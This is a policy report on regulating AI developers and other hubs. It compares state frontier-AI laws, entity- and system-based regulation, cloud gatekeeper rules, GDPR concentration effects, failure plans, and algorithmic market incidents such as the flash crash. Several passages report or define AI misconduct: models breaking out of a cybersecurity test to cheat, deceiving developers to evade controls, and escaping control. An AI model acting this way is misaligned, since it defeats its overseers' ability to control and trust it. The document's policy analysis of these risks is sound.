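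Revenue is easy to check, but a start-up can spend $2 billion on training before it sells much. New York's original test would have made such a start-up a large developer, but now it has only the lighter duties until its sales grow.

The original New York law also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs. A distilled model can acquire many of the larger model's abilities with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the present test can miss it.

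These rules do not cover integrators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user. The bond sell-off could cost investors far more than $1 billion and still not qualify, because selling bonds is not one of those three things.

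Even the Hugging Face intrusion may not have been reportable in California. An incident that causes no death, injury or catastrophe is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk and must not be the result of a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test to cheat. Lawyers could argue about whether that was deception and what the test was designed to provoke.

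### Federal plans

In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described the state laws as an emerging "de facto national framework" and considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term. The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. One of them supports an executive order of 2 June 2026 and lets the federal government review frontier AI systems. Its terms are confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish them.

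On 29 September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description of the accord, but large developers cannot opt out of their duties under state law. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

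Press reports have also described a possible AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that American brokerage firms must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. An AI version could pay for technical experts more easily than a government office can, and compulsory membership would remove the accord's main weakness.

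But FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can anger any one of them without endangering its budget. If six AI developers funded a watchdog equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget. They would probably also employ most of the people qualified to work for it. A federal agency with the power to reject the watchdog's rules would therefore matter even more for AI than it does for brokers.

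### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should select which companies to regulate based on characteristics of the companies rather than of their models. They use SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, to show how a compute threshold can go wrong. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which performed better by working longer on each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The smaller model would almost certainly have been below the bill's threshold.

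Training computation is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include a training run that fails and has to restart, or all the computation used by a model that keeps learning after its release. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a new model with too little computation to meet the threshold. Legislators could settle these points, but three states might settle them in three different ways, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

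If the law instead applied only after a developer found that its model had a dangerous capability, such as the ability to deceive people, the developer would have a reason not to test for it.

Another part of the argument is that a rule about models cannot cover some risks. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It might use a model privately to trade on financial markets, where the danger also depends on its staff, strategy and other software. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a skilled agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology is combined with a weak model that has that knowledge.

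Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

They therefore suggest, as an illustration, that the law cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They do not commit to particular duties, which could range from disclosure to inspections like those of nuclear plants. The table applies their test and the existing ones to three invented companies.

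| | Start-up with few sales | Large company with efficient models | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for its largest model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| AI research and development | $2 billion | $4 billion | $100 million |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Presumed | Presumed | No |
| State laws | Lighter duties only | No | No |
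| Spending test | Yes | Yes | No |

The spending test closes the gaps for the start-up and the large company. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, and ordinary officials can understand it. A company might try to hide its spending by dividing it among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few candidates.

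Their answer is weaker for dangerous models from companies that spend less. They concede that if such models became common, rules for the largest companies would be necessary but not sufficient. In the preamble to SB 53, the legislature similarly acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

Spending has the same weakness as computation as a criterion for choosing hubs, because it does not measure how much other firms depend on a company. A company that spent $1 billion on research with no customers might well deserve supervision because its research is dangerous, but its closure would have little effect on other firms.

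The state laws are in practice a compromise between the two approaches. They use a model to identify the company and also regulate some of the company's internal conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

### The argument for regulating the model

A bank that builds on a model inherits any faults in it, as does everyone else who uses that version, but does not inherit the developer's hiring procedures or risk committee. The developer's tests are useful to the bank mainly if they cover the version it bought.

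A model can also reach customers through several sellers, or outlast its developer. If a company publishes a model's weights and then goes bankrupt, there is no longer a developer to supervise, but thousands of firms may still be running the model. A public record of the model's weaknesses would help those firms, no matter who wrote it.

It is hard to say when a changed model becomes a new one, because developers adjust weights, combine models and change the software around them, sometimes without announcing a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by requiring the company to report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to add substantial risk, whatever the company calls that decision. A supervisor could work with such reports, but the bank would still need to know whether an update had changed the model it tested. It would therefore want version numbers and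 advance notice even under a law that regulates companies.

### The argument for regulating the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone. In one of their examples, a criminal asks a model to write a polite email inviting customers to open a link, then adds the dangerous link afterwards. The request looks the same as one from an honest business, so the model has no information to distinguish them. An email provider that can see the link and the sender is better placed to stop the fraud.

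The argument is persuasive for harms that depend on context, including most fraud and many mistakes in medicine or lending. It applies less well to faults that training has put into the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that users are badly placed to discover that a model tends to deceive them. Some of those users will also be harmed by the deception.

Rules for every use can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other important services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chose who saw it. A narrower law could avoid that result, but it would still have to cover thousands of deployers, many of which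 know little about the model inside their product.

### Modified models and combined models

Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and publishes its weights. Another company then removes the safeguards with a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training and offers the result to anyone who asks. Under SB 53, publishing the weights counts as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish its report by then. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The company that modified the model has not used that much, so apparently neither state's law covers it.

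A law about companies could make the original developer consider this danger before publishing the weights, but it could not undo the release. A law about systems could cover the second company if that company ran a recognisable business. It would do little about a fraudster running the modified model at home, who would already be breaking the criminal law.

Combining models creates a different gap. Suppose an integrator sells loan software that uses models from two providers. The first model reads an applicant's payslip and correctly reports an income of £3,000 a month. The second takes yearly income as its input, so it treats the applicant, who earns £36,000 a year, as earning £3,000 and recommends rejection. Each provider can show that its model worked as documented. The integrator made the mistake when it joined the models, and testing the whole product would probably reveal it.

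None of the state laws requires the integrator to run those tests. The EU regulates software that assesses people's creditworthiness as a high-risk system, but the main duties will not apply until December 2027.

Regulating systems one at a time also misses shared dependence, since 300 lenders could each pass the same test without learning that they all use the same model. Someone has to look across the systems, and the most practical way is to count how many use each model.

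### One model from training to savings advice

The existing laws can overlap on a single product. Suppose OpenAI trains a model and uses it in ChatGPT, and a software vendor also builds the model into a savings assistant for 40 European banks. The assistant runs on Microsoft's cloud.

The AI Act applies to the model whether a saver uses it through ChatGPT or through a bank's app. Assuming the model is above the EU threshold, OpenAI has the extra duties for systemic risk, and it must also give the vendor technical information. The Digital Services Act applies only to ChatGPT, and only its search feature is certain to be covered. The same model may therefore give a saver the same answer in the bank's app without that Act applying.

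SB 53 applies to OpenAI as a company, assuming it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law covers OpenAI's framework and its internal use of its models, but not the vendor that supplies the banks' assistants. Microsoft is on the EU and UK lists of critical suppliers to finance, so regulators can examine how it keeps its cloud service running. The banks remain responsible for their assistants. Their registers should name the vendor, but may omit OpenAI if the assistant does not support a critical function.

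The table shows which of the four hub regimes would apply to four events.

| Event | AI Act: the model | Digital Services Act: ChatGPT | SB 53: OpenAI | Financial rules: Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights | Duties to protect the model and report a serious breach | Probably not | Security duties; a report only in extreme cases | Only if its cloud service is involved |
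| Microsoft's cloud fails for a day | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT's search repeats a false story about an election | Possibly, as harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Savers all receive the same sound advice to move their money | Probably not | Doubtful | No | No |

The overlap is greatest for the theft. OpenAI would have to describe its security to both the AI Office and the public in California, and could probably reuse much of one document for both. The rules for reporting the theft are less consistent. OpenAI would have five days under the EU's Code of Practice and 15 in California, which requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Microsoft might have to inform financial regulators separately. One authority could therefore learn of the theft within days while another heard nothing.

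None of the laws covers the savings advice. In a hypothetical case, a rumour spreads about a bank with €20 billion in deposits. The EU's guarantee covers up to €100,000 per depositor per bank, and €4 billion of this bank's deposits are above that limit. Worried savers ask ChatGPT or another bank's assistant what to do, and the model correctly tells them to move any money above the guarantee. If savers withdraw half of the €4 billion that day, the bank loses 10% of its deposits.

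The advice is sensible for each saver and does not require an advanced model, so OpenAI could argue that the risk is outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Digital Services Act does not list threats to financial stability among its risks. SB 53 would apply only if the model had committed a crime or escaped someone's control, and neither has happened. Microsoft's cloud has also worked without fault.

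Banking supervisors have a responsibility here because they require banks to hold cash and other assets they can sell quickly. To judge how much is enough, supervisors would want to know how many savers might receive the same advice within an hour. OpenAI can count some of the conversations in ChatGPT, and the vendor or the banks can count those in the assistant. None of the four regimes clearly requires anyone to combine those counts before savers start moving their money.

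## Whether designation entrenches AI and cloud companies

Financial regulators accept that many firms depend on Microsoft's cloud and try to make it more reliable, while competition regulators would rather make it easier to leave. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). ACM, the Dutch competition authority, helped with the investigation and says the DMA aims for a level playing field that gives small businesses more room to grow.

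These two approaches can conflict. Supervision might strengthen a hub by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford, by giving it an official status that customers mistake for a mark of quality, or by convincing its lenders that the state would rescue it.

### Amazon and Microsoft become cloud gatekeepers

The Commission usually designates DMA gatekeepers using size thresholds, which Kirkwood (2026) sets out in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. The company needs annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

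Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough, but their cloud services did not meet all the thresholds. Most of this cloud business comes from contracts with organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. If a hotel chain runs its booking site on AWS, the user could be the chain, its staff or every guest who books a room.

The Commission can still designate a service below the thresholds if an investigation finds that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that the service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and that its position is entrenched and durable. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists some of the evidence considered, including size, lock-in, switching costs and whether the company also owns related businesses. Reaching that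 preliminary position took just over a year, whereas the Commission has 45 working days to designate a company that reports meeting the thresholds.

The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* reports that AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. It adds that customers depend heavily on them, that proprietary technical features make it difficult to switch, and that large investments in AI reinforce their position. In June the Commission had already found that AI tools and partnerships were a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud company. A bank might therefore choose a cloud service for the AI models it offers and later find that the rest of its software is tied to the same supplier.

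The companies have six months to comply. They must let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict customers from switching between software services they reach through the cloud. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the companies cannot use information from the services they host to compete with other companies, or impose disproportionate penalties on customers who end a contract. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026).

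Kirkwood notes that legislators wrote few of the DMA's other duties with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the duties suit the cloud market. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* supports the designation but still calls for targeted amendments. The investigation followed several major outages, but the DMA's duties concern competition. They would limit the damage from an outage only if customers used them to spread their work among several suppliers.

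*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud. When the investigation began, the Commission's spokesman said that Google was playing "a less important role for now", according to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*. Google has about 14% of the world cloud market and Microsoft's Azure has 21%. Competition law often restrains the leaders to help challengers, but Google is an unusual challenger because, as the Open Markets Institute points out, its cloud business also strengthens it in AI, search and video.

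The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) makes a more basic objection, that businesses do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. This has some merit, because a shopper chooses to visit Amazon's marketplace, while a hotel guest never chooses AWS and may not know that the hotel uses it. But legislators included cloud computing in the DMA's list of services, and the hotel cannot take online bookings if its cloud service fails.

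### Compliance costs after the EU's data protection law

Suppose complying with a law costs every AI provider €5 million a year in legal fees, testing and audits. A provider with revenue of €20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on compliance, while one with €20 billion would spend 0.025%. The smaller provider might close or sell itself to the larger one.

Economists can study this problem using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to firms of any size. In slides on its effects, the economist Jiménez Hernández cites industry estimates that compliance costs about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and more than €70 million for a large organisation. The large organisation pays about 40 times as much, but it may have a thousand times the revenue.

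Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used through 2018 for tasks such as selling advertising, counting visitors and hosting videos. They repeatedly visited each site through a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors the site contacted. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%.

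Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Suppose one vendor serves 400 websites and three others serve 200 each. The index is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.28. If each small vendor loses 50 websites and the large one loses none, total use falls by 15%. The index rises by 12%, to about 0.315, because the large vendor has a bigger share of the smaller market even though it gained no customers.

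In the real data, vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher than before. The recovery is hard to interpret because use of vendors had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean comparison group for the later months. Regulators also did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the rules. A law that officials enforced from the start might have had a more lasting effect.

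Concentration increased because of the websites' choices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favour large vendors because they offer a better product or lower legal risk. A bank may likewise feel safer with a well-known AI provider, since it remains responsible for its suppliers' failures. Exempting small AI providers from every duty would not remove that preference.

Other studies of the GDPR disagree about how serious its side effects were. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of these apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts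 of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

The costs look smaller in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which uses seven years of a cloud company's records to compare EU firms with similar American firms. The EU firms cut the data they stored by 26%, as the researchers would expect if the law had raised the cost of data by 22%. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Larger firms that relied more on computation than on data had smaller increases, according to Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry*.

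After the GDPR, some markets barely became more concentrated, or became less so. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared the companies that track users inside mobile apps in 2017 and 2020. The concentration index rose from 0.112 to 0.115, but a version that gave more weight to popular apps fell from 0.071 to 0.067. The law also created a market for tools that ask website visitors for consent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) counted fewer than 20 of these tools before the GDPR, 35 by the end of 2019, and another 30 that arrived in 2020. The early leader had more than 40% of the market but quickly lost share. Laws on AI could similarly create work for new auditing and testing companies.

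For AI, these studies are more relevant to rules for thousands of integrators and deployers than to duties for a few hubs. A compliance cost of €5 million might make an integrator with 12 employees give up, but it would not stop a company that can spend $2 billion on training a model.

### Exempting small firms and charging large ones

Supporters of designation can reply that it avoids the GDPR's problem by exempting small companies. In the American state laws, for instance, most duties start at $500 million in revenue. A regulator can also increase the duties as a company grows, so that they act as a tax on size.

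The table compares a flat duty costing €5 million a year with a graduated one. The graduated duty costs nothing for the first 1,000 firms that depend on a provider and €2,000 for each additional firm.

| Firms that depend on the provider | Flat duty, per firm | Graduated duty, total | Graduated duty, per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| 2,000 | €2,500 | €2 million | €1,000 |
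| 20,000 | €250 | €38 million | €1,900 |

A flat duty favours the largest provider, while a graduated duty burdens it most. The surcharge on global banks is also graduated, but it has had little clear effect on how systemically important they are. Designation was only part of the reason GE Capital shrank.

A tax on size weakens a hub only if customers can leave. If switching costs a customer €50,000, the largest provider could add the €1,900 to its bill and lose very few customers. A graduated duty can still be worthwhile if the money pays for something useful, such as spare computing capacity, but the regulator should not expect it to make the market less concentrated.

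### Official status as a selling point

Nobody appears to have measured whether designation wins a supplier more customers. The EU and UK lists of critical suppliers to finance are too new for a long-term study. Officials will eventually have the data for one in financial firms' contract registers, which they could use to compare designated suppliers with similar ones that narrowly missed designation.

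Legislators and regulators evidently thought designation might be valuable to suppliers. Suppliers can ask to join the EU's list, and UK regulators forbid designated suppliers to suggest that the status is an endorsement. The UK rule prevents misleading advertisements, but a bank's purchasing manager can still choose a company because it is on the list and she thinks nobody will blame her for choosing it.

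The companies' behaviour is some evidence of whether designation entrenches them. The largest providers told the UK's Treasury Committee that they supported being supervised as critical suppliers, but Amazon is going to court over a designation that would help its customers leave. The providers may support supervision because they expect it to reassure customers, or they may just find it cheap and prefer not to argue with financial regulators.

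### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could help the company borrow for chips and data centres. She retracted the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, also ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

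The dispute continued after these denials. OpenAI, which then expected annual revenue of about $20 billion, planned to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In October it had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and had recommended loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman distinguished help for American chip factories from guarantees for OpenAI itself. Later in November Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, which critics took as an argument for a future rescue.

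The US government does not appear to have promised since then to guarantee any AI developer's debts. But the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the Senate bill that would take half the equity of certain AI companies, could create an implicit guarantee. The government would lose money if a developer it half owned failed, so lenders might expect it to prevent the failure.

It is too early to say whether lenders already expect a rescue. Economists cannot measure this implicit guarantee with certainty even for banks, and leading AI developers have much shorter records as borrowers. If one can borrow cheaply, its lenders may expect the state to rescue it, or they may just expect AI to be very profitable.

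### Saving the service without saving the creditors

Sacks's argument covers customers, who can move to another developer, but not lenders, who cannot withdraw money the developer has already spent. A government might therefore have no reason to save the developer's service but still feel pressure to protect the banks and pension funds that paid for its data centres. It might also have reason to keep the service running because customers need it for a few more months, even if the lenders can afford their losses.

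Suppose a provider fails with debts of €30 billion while 2,000 organisations rely on its model for work they cannot interrupt. These customers pay €50 million a month in fees, but running the model for them costs €70 million. Somebody would have to provide €120 million, or 0.4% of the debt, to keep the service going for six months while the customers move elsewhere, and the shareholders and lenders could still lose everything.

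The UK has a procedure like this for energy companies. When Bulb, which supplied about 1.5 million households, failed in November 2021, the state lent money to a special administrator who kept the supply going until a rival took over the customers. The customers of 2e2, a British data-centre company that failed in 2013, had no such protection. The administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the computers running while the customers retrieved their data.

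If a company that runs an essential AI model fails and there is no continuity plan, the government's quickest way to keep the model running may be to pay all the company's debts. Lenders who foresee this may charge the company less for risky loans. A continuity plan can weaken this implicit guarantee by giving the government a cheaper option, as long as lenders believe the government would use it.

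### Making a hub easier to replace

The EU already has rules on portability, the ability to move data and software to another supplier. The Data Act requires cloud companies of every size to support switching and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for it. The DMA's duties for AWS and Azure add to these requirements.

Moving the data may not be enough to switch AI providers. Suppose an insurer has used 20,000 past claims to adapt a provider's model. It can take the claims to a rival and repeat the training, but if the provider keeps the model's weights secret, the insurer cannot take the adapted model. The rival's model will also make different mistakes, so the insurer has to test everything again. A useful portability duty would cover instructions, training examples and test results, in a format that other providers' tools can read. Customers would still need to practise switching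 before an emergency.

Customers also need other providers with enough spare capacity to take their requests. Suppose three providers handle 40, 35 and 25 million requests an hour. If the largest fails, the other two must handle 67% more requests than usual, which they probably cannot do. If only a quarter of the lost requests are urgent and the other two take only those, the increase is 17%, which is much more realistic. Regulators could therefore ask firms to identify their urgent uses and reserve capacity for those alone.

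A provider could sell ten banks reservations on the same spare computers, assuming that the banks will not all need them on the same day, but they will when a hub fails. No single bank can see this, so the regulator would have to compare total reservations with actual capacity. The second model also has to run on a different company's cloud, or one outage could stop both models.

Wind-down plans would help customers who cannot switch quickly. The UK's rules for critical suppliers already require something similar, but they do not yet apply to any specialist model developer. A plan for a widely used model might include:

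- a list of customers who cannot stop using it at short notice
- cloud contracts that remain in force if the developer becomes insolvent
- money set aside for several months of computing and for the engineers who run the model
- a secure copy of the weights, with a licence for whoever takes over.

The copy of the weights would need strong protection, since a thief could use it too. Publishing the weights instead would let customers run the model themselves, but would be a bad idea for a model that can help with cyberattacks. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That is useful if the company retires a model, but the promise could end if the company goes bankrupt, just when its customers need the weights.

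A plan should also cover ordinary model retirements, because developers withdraw models far more often than they go bankrupt. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Most of those users had lost a familiar tool, but a hospital that had spent months testing a model would need notice and time to test its replacement.

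If a developer fails, the most obvious buyer is another large developer, which could then become even harder to replace, as UBS did after it bought Credit Suisse. Moving the customers to several smaller providers would avoid this but take longer, so the plan would have to set aside enough money to keep the old model running until every customer had moved.

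## Trading and pricing algorithms: interaction with no single culprit

Spare capacity and wind-down plans help customers when a hub fails, but interactions between algorithms can cause harm even when nothing has failed. The best-documented cases come from trading and online pricing. In one, prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading for five seconds, but experts were still arguing years later about what had caused the fall.

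### The $23 million textbook

The invented example of two booksellers' pricing programs has a real counterpart. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies of an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, for more than $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the sellers' pricing rules by checking the page repeatedly. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

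Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubled about every three days. On Eisen's second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds took it to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Eisen did not see how the spiral began, but to reach that peak from $135 would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97.

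Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither rule was dangerous alone. Against a rival with a fixed price of $50, bordeebook's rule would have set a price of $63.53 and stayed there. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have drifted down.

Amazon could have stopped the spiral without knowing either rule, for example by holding any new price more than 20 times that of the cheapest used copy, or about $711, until the seller confirmed it. A spiral that began at $135 would have hit that limit after a week. Asking for confirmation would work better than a fixed ceiling because some rare books are worth thousands. The episode probably harmed nobody, since readers could buy a used copy, but similar loops in financial markets can be expensive.

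### The flash crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next 15, with no news to explain either movement. That autumn, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

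The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
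| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, which have bought some of these contracts, begin to sell them |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but their combined holdings grow by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

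The mutual fund company had set its program to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, whatever the price. High volume usually means that many people want to trade, which makes it a reasonable time to sell. But high-frequency traders can also create volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the sales target for the next is 900. If the same contracts then circulate until volume reaches 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

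Other firms spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares. Many of the usual buyers of shares had withdrawn, so some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", very low bids that dealers had posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, then returned to almost $40 within a minute. Investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

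CME's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini when the waiting orders would have moved its price by more than six index points. Buyers were then offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it did each morning. It did not need to know who was selling or why. CME's markets had at least 77 such pauses that year, eight of them in equity products.

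CME Group (2010) credits the pause with allowing buyers to return. The timing supports this, although the exchange was praising its own safeguard. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found another possible explanation. Reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Buyers may have returned because they could trust the data again. The two explanations are compatible, since the pause may have allowed the reports to catch up.

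### The dispute over the cause

The joint report emphasized the sell program most. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours because its staff and software had also factored in price and time. But a large sale is not misconduct, and traders were already unusually nervous that day before the program started.

High-frequency traders, another obvious suspect, did not change how they traded during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, and found that the relationship between these firms' buying and selling and the price stayed the same. These firms and slower dealers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

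In April 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders that he intended to cancel. His program placed very large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close, to give a false impression that many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash and sold only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20% to 29% of visible E-mini sell orders. Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) reports that the investigators in 2010 had the exchange's complete record of orders but did not look for spoofing.

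Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders. Neither crime requires proof that he caused the crash, and he had cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m., about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he was sentenced to a year of home detention after helping the government identify other cheats.

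Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, because orders so far from the market price had almost no measurable effect on later prices. They say they cannot rule it out, since some trading programs may have been looking for such orders. Nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked or can rerun the afternoon without Sarao.

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, because both are complex and their parts affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. In such a system, an accident may require several ordinary actions, none of which could cause it alone. Courts can punish a spoofer, but that would not have protected the market from the next large sale on a day when traders were nervous.

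### Price bands, halts and brokers' checks

After the crash, American regulators and exchanges added safeguards at trading venues and at the brokers that send orders to them. They also got rid of stub quotes.

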